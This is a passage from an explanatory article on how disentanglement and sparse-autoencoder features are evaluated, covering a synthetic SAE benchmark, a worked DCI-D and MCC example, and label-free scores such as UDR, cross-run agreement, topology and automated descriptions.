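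2. **Correlation.** For each activation, draw one normally distributed number per feature, with correlations between the numbers. Feature *i* becomes active if its number exceeds $\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the chosen frequency and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. **Hierarchy.** Arrange 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. Switch off any feature whose parent is inactive, and let at most one child of each parent stay active.
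4. **Sum.** Multiply each active feature's direction by a random strength and add the results, along with a constant offset. On average, 34 features are active at once.

An evaluator can change any of these settings and see how the features change. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations, SAEs explained more of the variance but were slightly worse at detecting the true features. We would expect this result if the SAEs had merged features that occur together.

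The benchmark's version of MCC compares the SAE's directions with the true ones, so features that are often active together can't inflate the score. Random directions would score about 0.15, while Chanin's trained SAEs scored between 0.56 and 0.79. The best SAE type, Matryoshka, detected its matching features with an average F1 of 0.88. Linear probes reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so most of the information the SAEs missed was available in the activations.

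Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a minimum test because they think an SAE design that fails when every feature is a straight direction is unlikely to work on a real language model. This is plausible but not certain, because the artificial data could be harder than a real model in other respects. For example, they set the amount of superposition to roughly what a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but nobody knows how many features such a model has.

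Success on the benchmark is weaker evidence, because some features of real models may not be single directions and the right levels of correlation and hierarchy are unknown. The default correlations also look weak outside the trees. If the weights that generate them have a typical size of 0.1, most pairs of underlying numbers correlate at only about 0.05, compared with 0.78 for the lipstick and gender labels in the example.

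The benchmark reproduces several known results from language models, such as the finding that Matryoshka SAEs learn good features but have poor reconstruction. That is encouraging, but quite different settings might reproduce these results too. Rankings from artificial data also need checking on real activations. Top-K SAEs led in the synthetic experiment of Korznikov and colleagues, but not on real activations.

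### A worked evaluation

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 photographs with balanced labels for "female", "wearing lipstick" and "eyeglasses". Unknown to the evaluator, the network's three features are female + ½ lipstick, lipstick, and eyeglasses. The evaluation starts with the correlations between the labels:

| | Female | Wearing lipstick | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 1 | 0.78 | 0 |
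| Wearing lipstick | 0.78 | 1 | 0 |
| Eyeglasses | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The evaluator also reports the counts for the correlated pair: 445 women with lipstick, 445 men without it, 55 women without it and 55 men with it. A reader can then see that any claim about separating gender from lipstick depends on the 110 photographs in the last two groups.

For that pair, the table shows how much each feature's average changes between the two values of a label, first across all the photographs and then with the other label held fixed.

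| Feature | Gender, all photographs | Gender, lipstick fixed | Lipstick, all photographs | Lipstick, gender fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.78 | 2 | 2.56 | 1 |
| Second | 1.56 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Across all photographs, both features seem to respond to both labels. With the other label held fixed, the second feature responds only to lipstick, and the first responds half as strongly to lipstick as to gender. DCI-D with linear regression wrongly rates the first feature as more disentangled, giving it a score of 1 and the second 0.42, because the regression has to use the second feature to remove lipstick from the first.

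The evaluator computes the overall scores with and without each label. Each feature in the null baseline mixes the three attributes with weights of ⅔, ⅔ and −⅓, in a different order.

| Evaluation | DCI-D | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| All labels, original photographs | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| All labels, decorrelated test set | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Without "female", original photographs | 1 | 1 |
| Without "wearing lipstick", original photographs | 1 | 0.99 |
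| Without "eyeglasses", original photographs | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Null baseline, original photographs | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Null baseline, decorrelated test set | 0.04 | 0.67 |

DCI-D jumps to 1 when either correlated label is left out, which shows that the problem lies between those two labels. It falls to 0.53 without "eyeglasses", because that easy label had masked part of the mixing. MCC barely changes in any of these cases, and its 0.99 is less impressive given that thoroughly mixed features score 0.75 on the same photographs.

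In a real evaluation, the evaluator would average the null baseline over many random mixtures and add an untrained network. With noisy features, the evaluator would also give a margin of error for each fixed-label difference. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, that margin is about ±0.2 here, small enough to distinguish the first feature's response to lipstick from zero. An evaluator who also edits or removes features should report the side effects on related and unrelated controls separately.

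## Scoring features without labels

Decorrelated test sets, edited images and adjusted scores still need a list of labels. A label-free score would avoid the choice of labels and also work on unannotated data. But data alone can't show which features are disentangled, so every label-free score needs an assumption beyond the data.

### Why the data are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this with the theorem about alternative sets of independent factors described earlier. In symbols, if $z$ is the list of factors, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which

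$$P(f(z) \le u) = P(z \le u) \ \text{ for all } u, \qquad \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ almost everywhere, for all } i, j.$$

The first condition keeps the distribution the same, and the second mixes all the factors into every entry of $f(z)$.

The sum and difference are enough for normally distributed factors, as in the earlier example, but two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 need an extra conversion. Suppose their values are 0.8 and 0.5.

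1. Convert each value to the matching point on the normal curve, which gives 0.84 and 0.
2. Take the sum and the difference of the two numbers, each divided by √2. Both are 0.60.
3. Convert back to the even scale. Both are now 0.72.

If the first factor rises to 0.9 and the second stays fixed, both new numbers rise to 0.82. Yet over the whole dataset, the new numbers are independent of each other and evenly spread, as the original factors are.

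For any program that draws images from $z$, another program can therefore draw exactly the same images from $f(z)$. A network that recovers $z$ is disentangled if the first program made the images and entangled if the second did. Any score computed only from the images and the network is the same in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

The theorem applies to independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. A method could still succeed in practice if it favours one solution and the data have the structure it assumes.

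Independence between features can't serve as that assumption, because the entries of $f(z)$ are independent too. It is also hard to achieve. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which encode each image as a distribution over feature values. Stronger pressure towards independence generally made samples from these distributions less correlated but made the means, which researchers normally use as the features, more correlated. They found no reliable way to identify the good networks without labels.

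### Agreement between training runs

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, assume that disentangled networks resemble one another, while each entangled network mixes the factors in its own way. They base this on an earlier theoretical finding that variational autoencoders behave locally like principal components analysis. Such a network separates directions by how much they change the image. For example, moving an object usually changes more pixels than resizing it. Different runs should therefore find the same directions.

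Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), has five steps:

1. Train networks with several settings and many random seeds for each setting.
2. Pair each network with others that have the same settings but different seeds.
3. For each pair, build a table $R$ in which $R_{ab}$ is the strength of the link between feature *a* of one network and feature *b* of the other, ignoring its sign.
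4. Check whether each row and column has a single large entry.
5. Give each network its median score over all its pairs.

The score in step 4 is

$$\mathrm{UDR} = \frac{1}{d_a + d_b}\left[\sum_b \frac{(\max_a R_{ab})^2}{\sum_a R_{ab}} + \sum_a \frac{(\max_b R_{ab})^2}{\sum_b R_{ab}}\right],$$

where $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the numbers of features in each network that carry information about the image, and the outer sums cover only those features.

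Suppose two normally distributed factors are independent and the table contains correlations. Two networks that both separate the factors score 1. If each network rotates the pair of factors by a random angle, the median score is about 0.65. But if both rotate the pair by 45 degrees, they learn the same mixtures and score 1 again.

Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 3,600 networks trained on dSprites and Shapes3D. On average, its rankings correlated at 0.54 with those of four labelled scores, or at 0.60 when UDR also compared networks with different settings. The labelled scores correlated at 0.67 with one another on average. For MIG alone, the correlation with UDR ranged from 0.37 to 0.81, depending on the dataset, the type of network and the version of UDR. A few comparisons are enough, since in one test the correlation with a labelled score was 0.51 with five pairs per network and 0.61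 with 45.

This validation is partly circular. Duan and colleagues argue for label-free scores because a network may describe colour correctly but differently from the labels, as in the teapot example. In that case, a good label-free score should disagree with the labelled ones, so agreement can't be the test. The correlations show that UDR works reasonably well where the labels already work.

Where the scores disagreed, the researchers looked at the images. Two networks had similar scores on a labelled metric, 0.774 and 0.751, but their UDR scores were 0.444 and 0.607. Changing one feature at a time showed that the second network's features were better separated, in line with its higher UDR score. However, a person who judges such images also has a list of attributes in mind, even if it isn't written down.

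Tests on practical tasks depend less on the labelled scores. UDR correlated at 0.8 with the fairness of classifiers built on the features, compared with an average of 0.72 for labelled scores. But measuring fairness also requires labels, both for what the classifier predicts and for the attribute that should not affect its predictions.

Newer work still relies on labels for validation. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) learns features without labels by aligning sudden jumps in their density with the feature axes, but compares its method with others on MCC and DCI. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) also reports MCC. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) introduces a label-free separation index and calls it a "non-causal proxy" because recovering the true factors would require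 further evidence.

UDR also has two weaknesses, both noted in the paper that introduced it. It can't identify a single good network among bad ones, because no other network has learned similar features. It also doesn't penalise a network for missing factors, so networks that learn only a few factors cleanly often score higher than those that learn all of them. DCI-D can have the same problem.

### How far SAEs agree

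For SAEs, agreement between runs is often low. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE. The pairs shared 42 percent of their features with 32,768-feature SAEs on the small language model Pythia-160M, and 30 percent with 131,000-feature SAEs on Llama 3 8B.

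The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more training runs were added. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap between SAEs, while larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced it.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. Their score, PW-MCC, is the MCC between two learned dictionaries, computed from cosine similarities between decoder directions instead of correlations with labels. Top-K SAEs on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. This is consistent with the 42 percent, because these SAEs had half as many features and used a different part of the model, and the researchers had chosen the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC. The average also includes unmatched features, as 17 percent of the pairs had a similarity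 below 0.58. Average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common.

This approach assumes that the activations are sums of a few directions from a fixed dictionary. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem showing when this assumption is enough to determine the dictionary. Suppose two dictionaries of *m* features reconstruct the data exactly with *k* active features per example, and no two different choices of *k* features and strengths give the same activations. If the data also contain a particular set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples, the two dictionaries are the same except for the order and scale of their features.

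This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and very demanding. For 16 features with three active, the set has 940,800 examples. For 16,384 features with 64 active, the number of examples has more than 350 digits. In the later version of their paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) accept that nobody can verify the condition on real activations, and treat high agreement as empirical evidence only. They also warn that consistent features can have misleading explanations.

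A test of PW-MCC used synthetic data with 16 true features in eight dimensions. Top-K SAEs matched the true features with an MCC of 0.97 and standard SAEs with 0.63, and PW-MCC ended close to these scores in both cases. For standard SAEs, the two scores may agree only because both are near chance. By a rough calculation, two random sets of 16 directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6 after matching.

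In other synthetic tests, SAEs scored higher against the true features than against each other. With 160 SAE features for 80 true ones, the MCC with the true features was 0.95, but PW-MCC was 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute this gap to surplus capacity, which lets different runs learn different but equally good features. The averaging also contributes, because the MCC with the true features covers only the 80 best-matched SAE features, while PW-MCC covers all 160. With 80 SAE features for 800 true ones, the MCC with the true features was 0.75 and PW-MCC was 0.60.

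### Comparing agreement with random dictionaries

Two more recent studies measure agreement against a null baseline of random directions. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at an average best cosine of 0.73, 2.44 times the random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when computing time is limited, reconstruction can look finished while agreement is still within 1.5 percent of the null baseline.

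The ratio to the baseline can mislead when comparing models with different numbers of dimensions. Liu found ratios of 4.3 to 4.7 for SAEs on Pythia-410M, compared with 2.44 for the 128-dimensional model. The ratios are higher partly because Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, so random directions match less well, with a best cosine of only about 0.1. A ratio of 4.5 then corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.5, which is lower than the 128-dimensional model's 0.73. Reporting the cosine and the baseline separately avoids this confusion.

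Agreement can also be an artefact of training. In Liu's experiments, restarting inactive features raised agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level reached without restarts. The rise may have occurred because restarts often point features at badly reconstructed inputs, which may be the same in every run.

A shared random seed is a simpler cause of good matches. Paulo and Belrose discuss an earlier study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using SAEs from Google DeepMind's public collection, Gemma Scope. DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, so the starting weights may explain much of the matching.

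### Features that vary and features that recur

A single agreement score doesn't show which features recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 Top-K SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one SAE had a match in the other 95. On average a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

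The researchers compared the effects of removing stable features, which reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs, and unstable features, which appeared in at most 5 percent. Unstable features fired less than half as often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much more. Agreement across runs is therefore some evidence of how much a feature matters to the model.

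Low agreement doesn't mean the unstable features are noise, however. Their individual directions differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE learns different axes within that region. This is the same ambiguity as in the theorem of Locatello and colleagues. It can produce false negatives, because the model may have definite features there that no two SAEs divide up in the same way. But the shared region is large, with an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the whole space, so finding it again is less impressive than finding an individual feature again.

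### Why runs can agree on a mixed feature

High agreement between runs can also be a false positive. Training favours certain solutions, and if the favoured solution mixes two factors, every run will tend to mix them in the same way.

If two factors have a correlation of 0.78 and equal effects on the image, principal components analysis in a linear network finds their sum and their difference, the directions with the largest and smallest variance. Scaled to unit length, these have variances of 1.78 and 0.22. The gap is large enough that every run should find the same two directions, and UDR would be close to 1. Träuble and colleagues found this kind of mixture in networks trained on correlated factors. If the factors are independent, both directions have a variance of 1 and no pair of axes stands out, so different runs can find different directions. In this example, correlation makes the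 features both more consistent across runs and more entangled.

Sparsity sometimes favours separate features over mixtures of them. If two independent features are each active on 10 percent of inputs, an SAE with a unit for each uses an average of 0.2 units per input. Units for their sum and difference would both be active whenever either feature is, for an average of about 0.38. But sparsity can also favour mixing, as in feature absorption, so different runs could easily all learn a "starts with S" unit that doesn't activate on "short".

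### Geometry

Zhou, Zelikman and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Disentanglement of Deep Generative Models with Manifold Topology*, look at the shape of the generated data. For example, a network might produce points on the surface of a cylinder from two features, height and angle. Fixing the height leaves a circle, which has a hole, while fixing the angle leaves a straight line, which has none. If a feature encodes only height, fixing it at any value leaves a circle. If it also starts to change the angle at some value, the shape left by fixing it may change.

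The score works as follows:

1. Fix one feature at some value, vary the others and generate images.
2. Treat the images as points, join points that lie within a growing distance of each other, and record how long holes of each kind last.
3. Repeat this for other values of the feature and average the results.
4. Do the same for every feature and group those whose slices have similar holes.
5. Subtract the similarity between groups from the similarity within them.

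The score relies on different factors leaving slices of different shapes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when all the factors have the same topology, but they consider this unlikely for complex data. Partial failures seem more likely. In dSprites, an object's horizontal and vertical positions both vary along a line. Features for the two diagonals would mix these positions completely, but the slices would still have no holes, so in principle the score can't distinguish the diagonal features from ones that separate the two positions.

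Zhou and colleagues compared about ten kinds of generative network on dSprites, CelebA and a high-resolution version of CelebA. They report that their unlabelled score ranked the networks similarly to existing scores, such as MIG, whose values they took from other papers. Their labelled version, which compares slices of the generated data with slices of the real data at fixed label values, supports the unlabelled score less. The published averages give a rank correlation between the two versions of only 0.14 for the seven networks on dSprites and about −0.2 for the nine on CelebA.

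Zhou and colleagues expect a difference on CelebA because its 40 labels are an incomplete list. They consider the dSprites labels reasonable, so the low correlation on that dataset is harder to explain by missing labels. Noise may be the main reason, since the best network on dSprites scored 3.55 with labels and the standard deviation over five runs was 4.25.

### Training behaviour

Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger (2022), in *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors*, compare how networks learn as well as what they learn. They train several copies of a network from different random starts and record how the decoder responds to a fixed set of images after each epoch. They place these records in a common space and measure the distance between each pair of copies. They assume that settings that lead to disentangled features also make every copy learn in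 a similar way.

They tested the score only on dSprites, with 25 copies of each network in the largest test. Its rankings correlated at 0.69 with MIG and about 0.60 with two older labelled scores. Because the method compares averages over many copies, it can select good settings but not a good network among the copies. Like UDR, it can also reward consistent mixing.

One result raises doubts about the score. Learning was most stable in networks with four features, which Holtz and colleagues present as a success because they count four factors in dSprites, treating horizontal and vertical position as one. If each needs its own feature, there are five factors, and a network with four features can't separate them all. The next size they tried was eight, so four may just have been the closest option to five.

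The paper also shows that label errors don't affect its score, while MIG's correlation with its values under error-free labels fell to 0.67 at the highest noise level. This is an advantage when labels are poor, but it isn't evidence that the score measures disentanglement, because label errors can't affect any number computed without labels.

### Reconstruction and sparsity

Many SAE papers plot reconstruction error against the average number of active features, and prefer the SAE with lower error at the same number. This needs no labels, but it assumes that the correct dictionary also gives the best reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this assumption is false when the SAE is allowed too few active features.

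For example, suppose feature 1 occurs alone in half of the inputs and together with feature 0 in the other half. Both have strength 1 and point in perpendicular directions, and the SAE can use only one unit. A unit that points exactly along feature 1 has an error of 0 on the first half and 1 on the second, or 0.5 on average. Tilting the unit by 32 degrees towards feature 0 lowers the average error to 0.19. If the SAE could use two units, the correct directions would give no error, so tilting would not help.

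Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in a larger toy model with 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average, and random correlations between them. When the SAE was limited to five active features, the trained dictionary mixed correlated features and had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. The mixed dictionary would therefore look better than the correct one on a plot of reconstruction against sparsity. With a limit of 11, the SAE learned the correct features, and with 18 it mixed some of them again.

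They also started an SAE at the correct solution for a model with five features, of which two were active on average. When they limited the SAE to 1.8 active features, training moved it away from that solution. Units for features correlated with feature 0 took on some of its direction, or some of the opposite direction when the correlation was negative. The data and the limit cause this error, rather than an unlucky start, so separate runs would probably agree on the same wrong features.

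Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a label-free score, based on the decoder, for finding a better limit. For each input, they project the activations onto every feature's direction, including those of inactive features, then sort the values and take one well below the top. Features at that rank should be absent from the input, so the value should be near zero. Mixed features give larger values because they contain parts of many true features. In the toy model, the score was lowest at the correct limit of 11.

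On Gemma-2-2B the curve was less clear, with a long flat stretch in some layers. The score rose sharply when fewer than about 200 features were active, which was also roughly where sparse probing worked best. If that is the right level, many public SAEs have too few active features, since limits below 100 are common. But sparse probing uses more than 100 labelled tasks, so this check on the label-free score still depends on labels.

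The type of SAE adds its own assumptions about the data. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, point out that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others. Top-K SAEs give every input the same number of active features, even though some concepts need more dimensions than others. In their synthetic tests, Top-K SAEs poorly reconstructed concepts with more than *k* dimensions. A plot that averages over all inputs would not show which concepts were affected.

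### Automated descriptions

People or language models can also judge features without a fixed list of labels. In the automated test mentioned earlier, a language model describes a feature, then uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The feature's score is the share of correct predictions. This assumes that a good feature is one the judge can describe.

Paulo and Belrose scored descriptions on 100 texts that activated each feature and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, and features found in more runs tended to score higher. But some features with good descriptions appeared in only one of two runs. One feature detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865, although its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Disagreement between runs therefore doesn't mean a feature is meaningless.

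A good description doesn't guarantee a good feature either, since the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues scored almost as high as trained ones. The judge may also favour some kinds of features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 39 percent of the descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings, compared with 11 percent for stable features, and that stable features had better description scores. Part of the gap in scores could come from the judge, because language models read text in chunks and may be worse at spotting letter patterns than topics.

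With an open vocabulary, a judge can report that a feature responds to head pose even though CelebA has no such label. But the score still depends on which examples the judge sees. If the judge describes a lipstick feature as "woman", the description can score as well as the lipstick probe did for "female", unless the examples include enough women without lipstick and men with it. The evaluator therefore still has to choose control concepts.

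*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* raises a similar concern about features that seem to represent reasoning. Its results suggest that SAEs can favour simpler patterns that occur alongside reasoning, and it recommends trying to disprove the interpretation that a feature represents reasoning.

Description-based scores also don't penalise features that mix concepts unless the evaluator restricts the descriptions. A feature that fires for either tennis or violins gets a perfect score with the description "tennis or violins". Banning "or" would not be enough, because "women wearing lipstick" also describes a feature that combines two attributes. Whether that counts as one concept or two depends on the judge's vocabulary, much as "starts with L" can be one label or two.

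### Odd-one-out tests

An odd-one-out test avoids descriptions. The evaluator shows a person several examples that strongly activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asks which is out of place. If people pick the odd one out more often than chance, the other examples probably have something recognisable in common.

Mixed features can also pass this test. Suppose the feature for tennis or violins responds equally often to each, and a person sees five of its examples plus a picture of a cat.

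| Split of the five examples | Probability | Chance of finding the cat |
|---|---|---|
| All from one concept | 2/32 | 1 |
| Three and two | 20/32 | 1 |
| Four and one | 10/32 | 1/2 |

In the last case, the cat and the single tennis or violin picture both look out of place, so the person has to guess. Overall, the person finds the cat 84 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent by chance. The evaluator would probably conclude that the feature has one clear meaning.

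The choice of intruder matters as much as the choice of texts does when evaluating a description. If the examples all show women wearing lipstick, a man without lipstick stands out whether the feature detects gender, lipstick or both. A woman without lipstick is a more useful intruder. People may still pick her out, but she can be used only if the feature does not activate on her, which rules out a pure gender detector. To choose her, the evaluator has to suspect that lipstick matters.
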